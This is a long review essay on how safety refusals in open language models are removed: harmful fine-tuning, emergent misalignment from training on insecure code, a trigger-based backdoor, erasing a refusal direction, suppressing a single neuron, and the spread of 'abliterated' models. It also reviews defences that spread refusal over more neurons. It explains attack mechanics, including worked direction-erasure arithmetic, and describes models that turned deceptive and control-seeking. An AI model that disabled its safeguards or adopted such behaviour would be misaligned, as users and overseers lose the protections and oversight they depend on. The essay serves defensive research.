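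The shallowness of safety training helps explain why these attacks work so quickly, but it is a weaker explanation of why they work at all. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded only 2.8% of the time. Harmful fine-tuning still broke this model's safety training, though it was less successful in several cases.

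Guo and colleagues locate the weak point in the network's last layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusal still grew stronger from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing any weights, and a few safety examples restored the refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also reports that a model's internal state can indicate harm far into an answer, even as the model continues writing it.

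These two explanations are compatible, because Guo and colleagues made their internal measurements at the first token of the answer. Together, the explanations suggest that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate. A model may recognise harm robustly but connect that recognition to its behaviour through a narrow link. Spreading the recognition over more weights would do little to protect the constraint if that link stayed so easy to override.

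### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning is harder to control when an attacker wants to change one habit and leave everything else alone than when the attacker wants a broad change, such as removing refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts the 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues that revealed this problem. They fine-tuned models to respond to programming requests with insecure code that the requests had not asked for. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively or expressed harmful preferences when answering questions unrelated to code. This is known as emergent misalignment.

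Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither group showed the effect, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant, since the assistant harms an unsuspecting user only in the main experiment.

According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect with narrow training in medicine, finance and extreme sports, and showed that low-rank adaptation can cause it. The kind of harm varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things.

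Studies disagree about how widespread the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and concludes that larger models are more prone to it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work that found the effect across model families and sizes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which it appeared with all four pretraining datasets compared. The effect is real, but neither an attacker nor an owner can count on it appearing in a particular model.

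Researchers still disagree about the cause. On one account, the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. A network could fit the insecure code narrowly, by learning to write bad code in certain circumstances and behave well otherwise, or broadly, by shifting towards the general character of someone who harms people, which it already represents from pretraining on text about many such people. *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that different narrow trainings converge on a similar internal direction, and that the broad solution reaches a lower loss and is more stable. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites studies in which researchers identified internal features for such characters and showed that these features help cause the effect.

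If this account is right, when a constraint generalises well from its training examples, an attack on it may generalise well too. Suppose a hundred behaviours all depend partly on one internal quantity that represents ill will. Safety training can improve all hundred by lowering it, even if the examples cover only ten of them. An attacker who raises it through examples of one behaviour can make the other ninety-nine worse. The attack by Yang and colleagues spread to new topics and languages in much the same way.

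### How precisely an attacker can aim

None of these attackers had to understand the network, and opacity did not slow them down. Opacity may matter more to someone who wants a specific change without side effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to teach a narrow task without the broad misalignment, but none clearly reduced the misalignment while fitting the task equally well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, however, found that in most cases, stopping the training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

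An attacker can also add training examples of behaviour that should stay the same. In 2023 Qi and colleagues used this approach to train a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The altered model's answers received the worst score on only 4.2% of plain harmful requests, compared with 63.3% of harmful requests containing the trigger. An attacker can therefore make fairly precise changes without reading the network's internals, at least when examples can express the desired behaviour.

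Such examples can protect only the behaviours that the attacker thinks of. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights which other behaviours depend on the same mechanisms as the one the attacker wants to change, so the attacker, like the owner, has to test for side effects. A model that secretly writes insecure code is much less useful to a saboteur if it also starts giving malicious advice in response to unrelated questions.

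## Refusal traced to one direction and one neuron

Fine-tuning removes refusals without the attacker learning how the model produced them. In 2024 researchers described a different kind of attack, which requires knowing one thing about the network's internals but no further training. Opacity ought to help against this attack, because it can't be carried out without that knowledge. How much it helps depends on how hard the knowledge is to get and how much of the network an attacker has to understand.

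### The residual stream

A chatbot's network passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For every token, it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that represents its working state at that point in the text. Each layer calculates something from the list and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the network converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

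Because layers add to the list instead of replacing it, a signal from an early layer stays available to all later layers. One layer might add a signal that a request involves a crime, and a much later layer might use that signal to make "I cannot" a likely opening for the answer.

In Llama 3 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so one can treat it as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed arrow of length 1 in the same space. The state's component along a direction is a number that measures how far the state points that way. Researchers had already matched directions to sentiment, humour and the topic of a text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) then studied refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

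For a two-dimensional example of erasing a direction, suppose the state is (7, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8).

- The component is 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5.
- Subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), leaves (4, −3).
- The new component is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.

If the network refuses whenever this component is large, it refuses at (7, 1) and complies at (4, −3). The part of the state at right angles to the direction is the same in both cases, so whatever else the network was representing there is unchanged. Conversely, adding (3, 4) to the state of a harmless request at (4, −3) moves it to (7, 1), and the network refuses.

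Neither of the two numbers carries the refusal signal by itself, so someone who inspected them one at a time would miss it. Guessing would also fail, because erasing a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would shrink the refusal component by only about one part in 4,096 on average. Opacity therefore protects the network from this attack almost completely until somebody identifies the right direction.

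### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues identified a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and produce unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

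The researchers could also build the erasure into the weights, so that anyone who runs an ordinary copy of the file gets the same behavior. This required neither the gradient-based training nor the examples of harmful answers that the fine-tuning attacks on refusal had used.

On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the results for Llama 2 depended heavily on the system prompt. The altered 7B model had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default prompt and 79.9% without it. For the 70B model, the rates were 4.4% and 62.9%. Three Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, had rates between 74.8% and 84.3% with or without it. Llama 2's prompt spells out safety guidelines, although further tests suggested that its wording does not fully explain the difference. The prompt made up for much of the learned refusal that Llama 2 had lost, but anyone who runs their own copy of the model can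 leave the prompt out.

These results show how a constraint can be distributed without being redundant. Weights in many layers contribute to a refusal, but their contributions combine in one direction, which later layers depend on. Erasing that direction removes all the contributions at once, so adding more weights that contribute to it would not help. A redundant safeguard would need a second route to refusal that did not use this direction. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that people append to a request to get past refusals, suppress the same signal, so some users had been exploiting the weakness without knowing it.

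Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that families of directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest. Erasing a direction left several components of refusal in place.

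This variety does not seem to give much protection. When Joad and colleagues pushed models along the different directions, the effects were similar. The models refused more of everything, including harmless requests, or less of everything. "A single direction" is therefore too simple a description of how refusal works, but the practical weakness that Arditi and colleagues found remains.

### One neuron

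A direction runs through the whole network, but in May 2026 three researchers at Apple reported a much narrower target. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) got models to stop refusing by interfering with one neuron in one layer. The smallest model had hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the largest had more than two million. Earlier studies had needed sets of neurons. One study they cite bypassed refusals in more than 20 open models by removing under 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers, with an average success rate of 76.9%.

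Kazemi and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, five from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3.1. They suppressed the chosen neuron by holding it at a fixed value opposite to its normal response to harmful requests, then gave each model 100 harmful requests. A gentler version made a large change only when the request would have activated the neuron. The table compares both versions with erasing the direction, averaged over the seven models. An answer counted as a success if another language model judged it coherent and not a refusal.

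| | Erasing the direction | Holding one neuron fixed | Gentler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 93.1% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| Change in score on a broad knowledge test | −0.3 points | −8.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Change in score on school mathematics | −0.5 points | −1.2 points | −0.1 points |

The cruder version lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score on the knowledge test by 18.2 points, while the gentler version lowered it by only 1.2. An attacker who takes some care therefore loses little of the model's capability.

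The neurons respond to more than alarming words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron responded to a request for help with murder but not at the end of a question about where to find "a murder of crows". In the four Qwen3 models with a published base version, Kazemi and colleagues found that the same neuron already largely separated harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training. In three of the four base models, it responded to the harmful words themselves. After safety training, it responded at the end of the request, just before the answer begins.

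Their explanation is that pretraining builds the detector and safety training connects it to refusal. The evidence comes from one family of models, but it fits the earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer and that recognising harm is partly separate from refusing. It would also explain why a short period of post-training can teach refusal. The model has already learned what harm looks like, which is the slow part, so post-training only has to add the link to refusal that the attack later breaks.

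In Qwen3 14B, tampering with either of two further neurons was also enough to disable refusal. These extra neurons made the safeguard easier to attack rather than redundant, because an attacker could choose any of the three.

### What switching a behaviour off reveals

Disabling part of a network can stop refusal even if refusal isn't stored there, just as pulling a fuse puts out the kitchen lights although the fuse doesn't produce the light. The experiment by Kazemi and colleagues leaves particular room for doubt because they held the neuron at a value that opposed its usual response instead of only silencing it. Some of the effect may come from that opposing signal rather than from the loss of the neuron's ordinary contribution. They showed that manipulating one neuron is enough to disable refusal, but not that refusal depends on that neuron in normal use.

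Much of the constraint seems to survive these attacks. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal. Anthropic's researchers modified a copy of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), to remove its refusals. Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, describes an example of the modified model's written reasoning. In response to a request for help with killing people, the reasoning went through ethical objections but concluded in favor of helping.

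*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, found that where a fact appears to be stored in a language model is a poor guide to which edits will change it. The paper examined a popular way of locating facts, in which researchers disrupt the network's internal state so that it gets a fact wrong, then restore the state piece by piece to see which piece brings the right answer back. Hase and colleagues compared the results with what happened when they edited the weights of different layers to change the fact, and edits often worked in layers other than the one where the fact appeared to be stored.

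This finding means that a more readable network does not automatically give an attacker a working edit, because even someone who knows where things are stored may intervene in the wrong place. But an attacker doesn't need to find where something is stored if an edit elsewhere has the desired effect, and with their own copy of the network they can try as many places as they like. Unlike a researcher trying to explain the model, they don't need to know why the edit works.

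Facts also seem harder to dislodge than refusals. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is readable even though it is spread out. The comparison with refusal is rough because the interventions and some of the models differ. But it suggests that learned content can be somewhat robust because it is spread over many parts of a network, even if those parts aren't opaque, and that ordinary chatbots' refusals have little of this robustness. Some researchers are now trying to train refusal to depend on more neurons.

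### Networks are becoming easier to read

Three years ago, most interpretability researchers did not expect to learn much from single neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. If so, anyone who wanted to interpret the network would first have to separate those concepts, usually by training a second network.

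In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition. His essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3 32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

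On his account, combinations of features in a neuron that look arbitrary usually developed step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was reasonable, but a person who saw only the final neuron might find the combination senseless.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump to 90% exaggerates the progress, because the model, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have all changed. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on where the thresholds are set. But Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed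 two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospels, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

Readable neurons do not make a whole network readable, however. Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a model uses few of its neurons at any one time. In the model they tested, keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts they examined raised the prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone trying to follow how a large model reaches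 an answer therefore has far more neurons to read, even if each one makes sense. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether these techniques work on architectures that companies keep private, but expects some of the techniques would.

Partial understanding of a network may help attackers before it helps owners, because an attacker can disable refusal by understanding one component well enough to interfere with it. An owner who wants to confirm that a constraint has no exceptions must consider every way the network could produce a forbidden answer, and understanding a few thousand neurons isn't enough for that.

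Studying neurons can also help a model's owners. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, which is useful to both attackers and owners.

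### Whether interpretability research arms attackers

The refusal direction is probably the clearest case of interpretability research giving attackers a practical tool. Arditi and colleagues presented it as both an insight and a jailbreak, and said they hoped it would inform the debate over releasing open models responsibly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists malicious exploitation among interpretability's risks, along with false confidence from partial or wrong explanations.

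Kazemi and colleagues defend publication by arguing that their paper barely changes the risk, because the attack requires access to a model's internals and anyone with that access can already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Given how reliably fine-tuning has worked on open models, the argument is convincing about whether an attack is possible, but weaker about how much effort it takes. A method that needs no harmful examples and preserves a model's abilities is easier to turn into a tool for people who don't understand the research.

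Others reply that openness lets more people find and repair weaknesses. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in an open letter in July 2026 that effective safeguards are easier to build for models that a broad community can examine. Wright reports that Meta, Microsoft and others endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Both camps have money at stake, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, the largest site that hosts open ones.

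The single-neuron study partly supports Huang's side. Kazemi and colleagues tested the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B as an alarm on a mix of harmful requests and safe ones that resemble them. It classified 90.2% of the requests correctly, the same share as Llama Guard 3, a separate network with 8 billion weights that Meta built for this task. The neuron flagged 95.0% of the harmful requests, compared with 83.4% for Llama Guard, but about 15% of its alarms were false, compared with 5% of Llama Guard's. A company could run such an alarm with almost no extra computation, since the model computes the neuron's value anyway.

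An alarm protects a model only if its operator wants the alarm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor the neuron, and its users cannot alter it. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can suppress the neuron and ignore the alarm, so knowing about the neuron favours defenders when the weights are secret and attackers when they are public.

### The spread of modified models

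Once one person has removed a model's refusals and shared the result, others can download it without knowing how to do the same. People who make such models call the process "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a report for the newsletter Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. This count of tags does not show how many distinct models lie behind the modified versions, how well each modification works or whether its maker erased a direction or used fine-tuning.

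Anthropic tested a modified copy of GLM-5.3, a recent and powerful model. The original scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The modified copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%, and Anthropic found no significant loss of ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that several simple techniques, including this one, had success rates between 64% and 100%. The attacks Anthropic tried against Claude models with their safeguards in place did not succeed. Secrecy explains part of that difference, since an outsider cannot erase anything from weights that Anthropic has not released.

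Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily break that rule, because the modified model may have no particular purpose. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had other unrestricted models on the site, and that Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

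Some companies openly market models with their refusals removed. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news agency report, describes a start-up that launched its own version of GLM-5.3 for security testing about a month after the original came out. The company says it removed the built-in refusals while preserving the model's reasoning and programming skills. Its models still won't produce sexual material involving children or text about self-harm. The US government's voluntary framework for safety checks before release does not cover open models, and no federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards.

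Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that this merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate flaws and that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but he considers that different from offering the finished models to everyone. Catherine Flick, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risk, because nobody can control a model after its release.

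Andrew Arditi, whose work made much of this possible, told Transformer that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that developers control completely and models with nearly every restriction removed, so that users could adapt a model without removing all its safeguards.

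## Refusal deliberately spread over more neurons

Kazemi and colleagues showed that an attacker who can interfere with a chatbot's network may need to silence only one neuron to stop it refusing. During 2026, several research groups tried to remove this weakness by training models to keep refusing after losing the parts that refusal usually depends on. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a learned constraint can resist tampering even when people can read it, because the attackers find the refusal neurons with much the same tools as the defenders.

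### Chains and spares

Suppose that refusal involves five parts of a network, and that each part survives an attack with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

- If refusal needs all five parts, it survives with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%.
- If any one part is enough, refusal fails only when the attack destroys all five. The probability of that is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so refusal survives 99.999% of the time.

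Refusal is distributed over five parts in both cases, but it is redundant only in the second. The higher figure also depends on the parts failing independently. If all five always fail together, refusal survives 90% of the time, the same as with one part.

Ordinary safety training seems to spread refusal across neurons without adding redundancy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of the neurons. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call current refusal mechanisms "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. When they erased a single refusal direction from each of four models, the models gave harmful answers to 60% to 92% of the test requests.

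### Training without the usual neurons

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes Distributed Safety Alignment, the most detailed attempt to spread refusal over more neurons. The method retrains a finished chatbot in four steps.

First, the researchers rank neurons by how much each one supports refusal. They pair harmful requests with refusals and calculate a loss L, which is low when the model is likely to refuse. For a neuron with output a, they estimate how much the loss would rise if the output were zero:

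rise in loss ≈ −a × ∂L/∂a

The last term is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's output increases. A neuron with an output of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6, so removing it should make refusal less likely. A neuron whose removal would make refusal more likely scores zero.

Second, they switch off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout retraining, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. Third, they switch off a random 15% of the other neurons' outputs, chosen anew at each training step, because refusal might otherwise become concentrated in another small group. Fourth, they train the disrupted model on 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on ordinary tasks to keep it useful. Afterwards they switch all the neurons back on. The finished model is no larger or slower than the original, and the training took about 15 minutes.

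A small calculation shows why random disruption favours spreading. Suppose refusal has a margin of 10, which could come from one neuron contributing 10 or from 100 neurons contributing 0.1 each. When training switches off a fraction p of the neurons and scales up the rest to keep the average the same, the margin varies from step to step with variance

p/(1 − p) × Σc²

where c is each neuron's contribution. With p = 0.15, the typical variation is about 4.2 for the single neuron and 0.42 for the hundred. The single-neuron version loses its entire margin 15% of the time, and training penalises it for each failure. The same spreading helps later against an attacker who deletes the ten most important neurons. The deletion removes the whole margin in the first version but only a tenth of it in the second.

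### How much pruning the new models survive

In the strongest pruning (neuron-deletion) test by Xie and colleagues, the attacker ranked each model's neurons anew by two methods and removed about 3,700 of them. Four original Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, then gave harmful answers to 248 to 279 of 313 harmful requests, while the retrained versions gave 9 to 30. Before the attack, the retrained models scored at least as well as the originals on science questions, school mathematics and truthfulness.

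A model can also pass such a test by refusing everything, so Xie and colleagues checked whether theirs still answered harmless requests. After pruning, the retrained 7-billion-weight model answered every harmless test request. When they switched off only 1,000 neurons during training instead of 8,000, the model gave no harmful answers under the same attack, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless requests.

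The researchers also let the attacker continue removing neurons, ranking the remaining ones again after each removal. To weaken refusals to a set level, the attacker had to remove 183 neurons from the original 7-billion-weight model and 8,004 from the retrained one. Because 8,004 is very close to the 8,000 neurons switched off in training, the attacker may have removed some neurons that the model had already learned to do without. But in a separate test with three rounds of pruning, the number of harmful answers rose only from 9 to 38 and then 39, even though the attacker had removed 10,191 neurons by the end.

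The method did badly on one model, LLaVA 1.5, which accepts images. After pruning, the retrained model gave harmful responses to 231 of 313 unsafe pictures, compared with 243 for the original. LLaVA 1.5 had responded harmfully to most of these pictures even before the attack, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how safe the model was to begin with.

### Three related methods

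Wang and colleagues introduced SafeNeuron, the first of these methods, in February 2026. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeNeuron as identifying the safety neurons once and freezing them, so that further training has to build other routes to refusal. In tests by Xie and colleagues, SafeNeuron helped less than their own method. After pruning, the SafeNeuron versions of the four Qwen2.5 models gave between 56 and 183 harmful answers.

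Gao and colleagues argue that a fixed list of refusal neurons goes out of date, because refusal moves to other neurons as the weights change. NeuronGuard therefore makes a new list every 200 training steps. At each layer, it trains a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the neurons' activity, and selects the 5% of neurons that contribute most to a "harmful" classification. It then trains the model to refuse both with and without these neurons, and penalizes differences between its responses in the two conditions. When the researchers used a fixed list instead, the attack success rate under pruning rose from 4% to 29%.

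In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) make one list of neurons but switch them off in stages, starting with the most important. Between stages they train the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and at the end they restore all the neurons. Switching off all the listed neurons at once worked less well, probably because it left too little of the model's safety behaviour to build on. They found no need to update the list during training, which suggests that an outdated list was a problem for NeuronGuard's design rather than for every method of this kind.

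All these methods add safety training as well as spreading refusal, so either could explain the improvement. Each group ran a comparison that helps to separate the two, and the results differ:

- Xie and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 7B in the ordinary way and with only one of their two kinds of disruption. These versions gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers after pruning, compared with 279 for the original and 9 for the full method. Most of the gain therefore did not require the full method.
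- Dashtbani and Dmitrienko scored answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Under pruning, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.71 originally, 0.52 after the safety training alone and 0.23 after the full method. Switching off randomly chosen neurons during the training gave 0.50, hardly better than switching off none.
- Gao and colleagues reduced the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 89% to 71% with refusal training alone and to 4% with the full method. But when they switched off the safety neurons without the penalty for inconsistency, the rate was 78%. Forcing the model to refuse without its usual neurons was not enough by itself.

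Addition by Subtraction worked much better when the defenders knew which neurons to switch off than when they chose neurons at random, so being able to read part of the network helped them build the redundancy. If the network had been completely opaque, they could have done little better than ordinary safety training.

### Many neurons, one direction

Even when refusal is spread over thousands of neurons, their contributions may still combine in a single direction. If they do, an attacker can remove refusal by erasing that direction, without targeting individual neurons.

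Xie and colleagues tried this, along with two pruning methods they had not used in their main tests. The table gives the number of harmful answers to 313 requests.

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Llama 3.2 3B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning by gradient | 238 | 9 | 305 | 15 |
| Pruning by weight and activity | 87 | 4 | 303 | 9 |
| Erasing the refusal direction | 299 | 289 | 133 | 17 |

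The retrained Qwen model could lose thousands of neurons and still refuse, but erasing one direction stopped its refusals almost as thoroughly as it had stopped the original model's. The Llama model resisted this attack much better, and so did the four models that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained. Erasing a direction gave these models harmfulness scores between 0.57 and 0.80 before Addition by Subtraction, and between 0.05 and 0.30 after it. Nobody has explained why spreading refusal over more neurons also protects some models against this attack but not others.

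Coalson and Hong spread refusal over directions instead of neurons. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal, erase it along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them. They call the goal "fail-closed", meaning the model should still refuse when part of the mechanism breaks.

The most informative experiment compared this method with a version that erased only the latest direction in each round. Both versions of Llama 3 8B ended up with several directions that could each cause refusals when the researchers strengthened them. When the researchers then erased all ten directions at once, the model trained with the full method gave harmful answers to 1% of requests, and the other model to 97%. Refusal was spread over several directions in both models, but it was redundant only in the one trained with the full method.

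That test used directions that Coalson and Hong had found during training, which the model had been trained to refuse without. They also searched the finished models for new refusal directions, as an outside attacker would. Erasing the direction found by the simpler of two search methods produced harmful answers to at most 1.5% of requests in four models. With the more powerful method, the rate was 17% on Llama 3 8B, down from 93% before the training, and at most 1.5% on the other three.

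Pruning also reduced the retrained models' general accuracy more. Three of the four original models gave harmful answers to at least 85% of requests after pruning that lowered their general accuracy by less than 8%. Reaching that rate with the retrained versions lowered accuracy by about 19%. Since an attacker usually wants a capable model, a constraint gains some protection if removing it damages other abilities.

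The extra directions did not protect every model against an attacker who writes the start of the model's answer. Given the first few words of a harmful answer, the retrained Llama 3 8B continued it more than 83% of the time. Its refusal had become redundant across directions but still depended on how the answer began.

The training also made refusal harder to read. In Llama 3 8B, the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests, but the last five were hardly active. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse by some nonlinear mechanism that a search for directions cannot detect. If so, some added opacity, as well as redundancy, hinders an attacker who relies on erasing directions, and the experiment can't measure how much each contributes.

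### What the attackers knew

A defence can look strong because nobody has designed an attack specifically against it. All four groups let attackers examine the finished model, but the attackers adapted to the defence to different degrees. The figures below are attack success rates, except for Addition by Subtraction, which has harmfulness scores from 0 to 1. The rows are not a ranking, because the models and attacks differ.

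| Method | What it spreads | Standard attack, before and after | Attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNeuron, as tested by Gao and colleagues | Neurons, listed once | 81–89% to 21–28% | Repeated pruning: 42% |
| Distributed Safety Alignment, on Qwen2.5 | Neurons, listed once, plus random disruption | 79–89% to 3–10% | Three rounds of pruning: 12% |
| NeuronGuard | Neurons, listed repeatedly | 81–89% to 2–4% | Full knowledge of the defence: 5–9% |
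| Addition by Subtraction | Neurons, removed in stages | 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33 | Three times as many rounds of pruning: 0.25–0.39 |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | Directions | 44–93% to 0–17% | Ten known directions erased in one model: 1% |

Gao and colleagues gave their attacker the most knowledge, including the model's weights and how the defence worked. One attack used NeuronGuard's method to find safety neurons, removed them over five rounds, and succeeded 9% of the time. Another looked for neurons that simple classifiers would miss and succeeded 5% of the time. Without the defence, the rates were 83% and 75%. These results are good evidence that the protection does not come from secrecy.

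But both of these attackers could only prune. An attacker who knew a defence well would choose the method that worked best against it. Against the retrained Qwen2.5 7B, that would be erasing the refusal direction, which succeeded on 289 of 313 requests, compared with 39 after three rounds of pruning. Gao and colleagues do not report testing NeuronGuard against this attack.

The NeuronGuard paper includes a proof that the method lowers an upper limit on the attacker's success, but the proof has little to do with redundancy. It assumes that exploiting any one exposed safety neuron is enough. If the attacker has a 10% chance with each neuron, 20 exposed neurons give a success rate of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and 10 give 65%. On this assumption, adding more safety neurons would make the model less safe. The limit falls because the proof treats the neurons that training switched off as out of the attacker's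 reach, although the released model uses them again. The evidence for NeuronGuard therefore comes from its experiments.

### No test against fine-tuning

None of the four papers reports an attempt to undo its defence by fine-tuning, the method that has removed refusals from nearly every open model researchers have tried. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude such attacks from the threats they consider. NeuronGuard operates while a developer fine-tunes a model for an ordinary task, such as sorting news stories, but that training includes the defence and has no harmful examples. In their comparisons, Gao and colleagues tested SafeNeuron only against pruning and hostile prompts, and Xie and colleagues tested it mainly against pruning.

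The omission matters because redundancy may protect much less against fine-tuning than against deletion. Suppose five routes each add 10 to a sum, and the network refuses whenever the sum is above zero. Someone who deletes routes must find all five, because any one that remains is enough to cause refusal. Fine-tuning can adjust all five together. If each training step lowers every route's contribution by 1, the sum reaches zero after ten steps, the same number as with a single route.

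Real routes might not weaken together. When Xie and colleagues pruned their model repeatedly, different neurons took over refusal after each round. If backups also took over one at a time during fine-tuning, an attacker would have to weaken each in turn, so redundancy would increase the amount of fine-tuning needed. Researchers could measure this by fine-tuning an original model and its redundant version on the same harmful examples and comparing how many steps each takes to stop refusing.

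Spreading refusal over more neurons probably makes tampering only modestly harder. Addition by Subtraction uses 1,000 examples of safety preferences and a similar number of harmless ones, and Distributed Safety Alignment takes minutes, so a little fine-tuning is enough to create the new routes. Harmful fine-tuning also broke the version of Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from a harmful opening.

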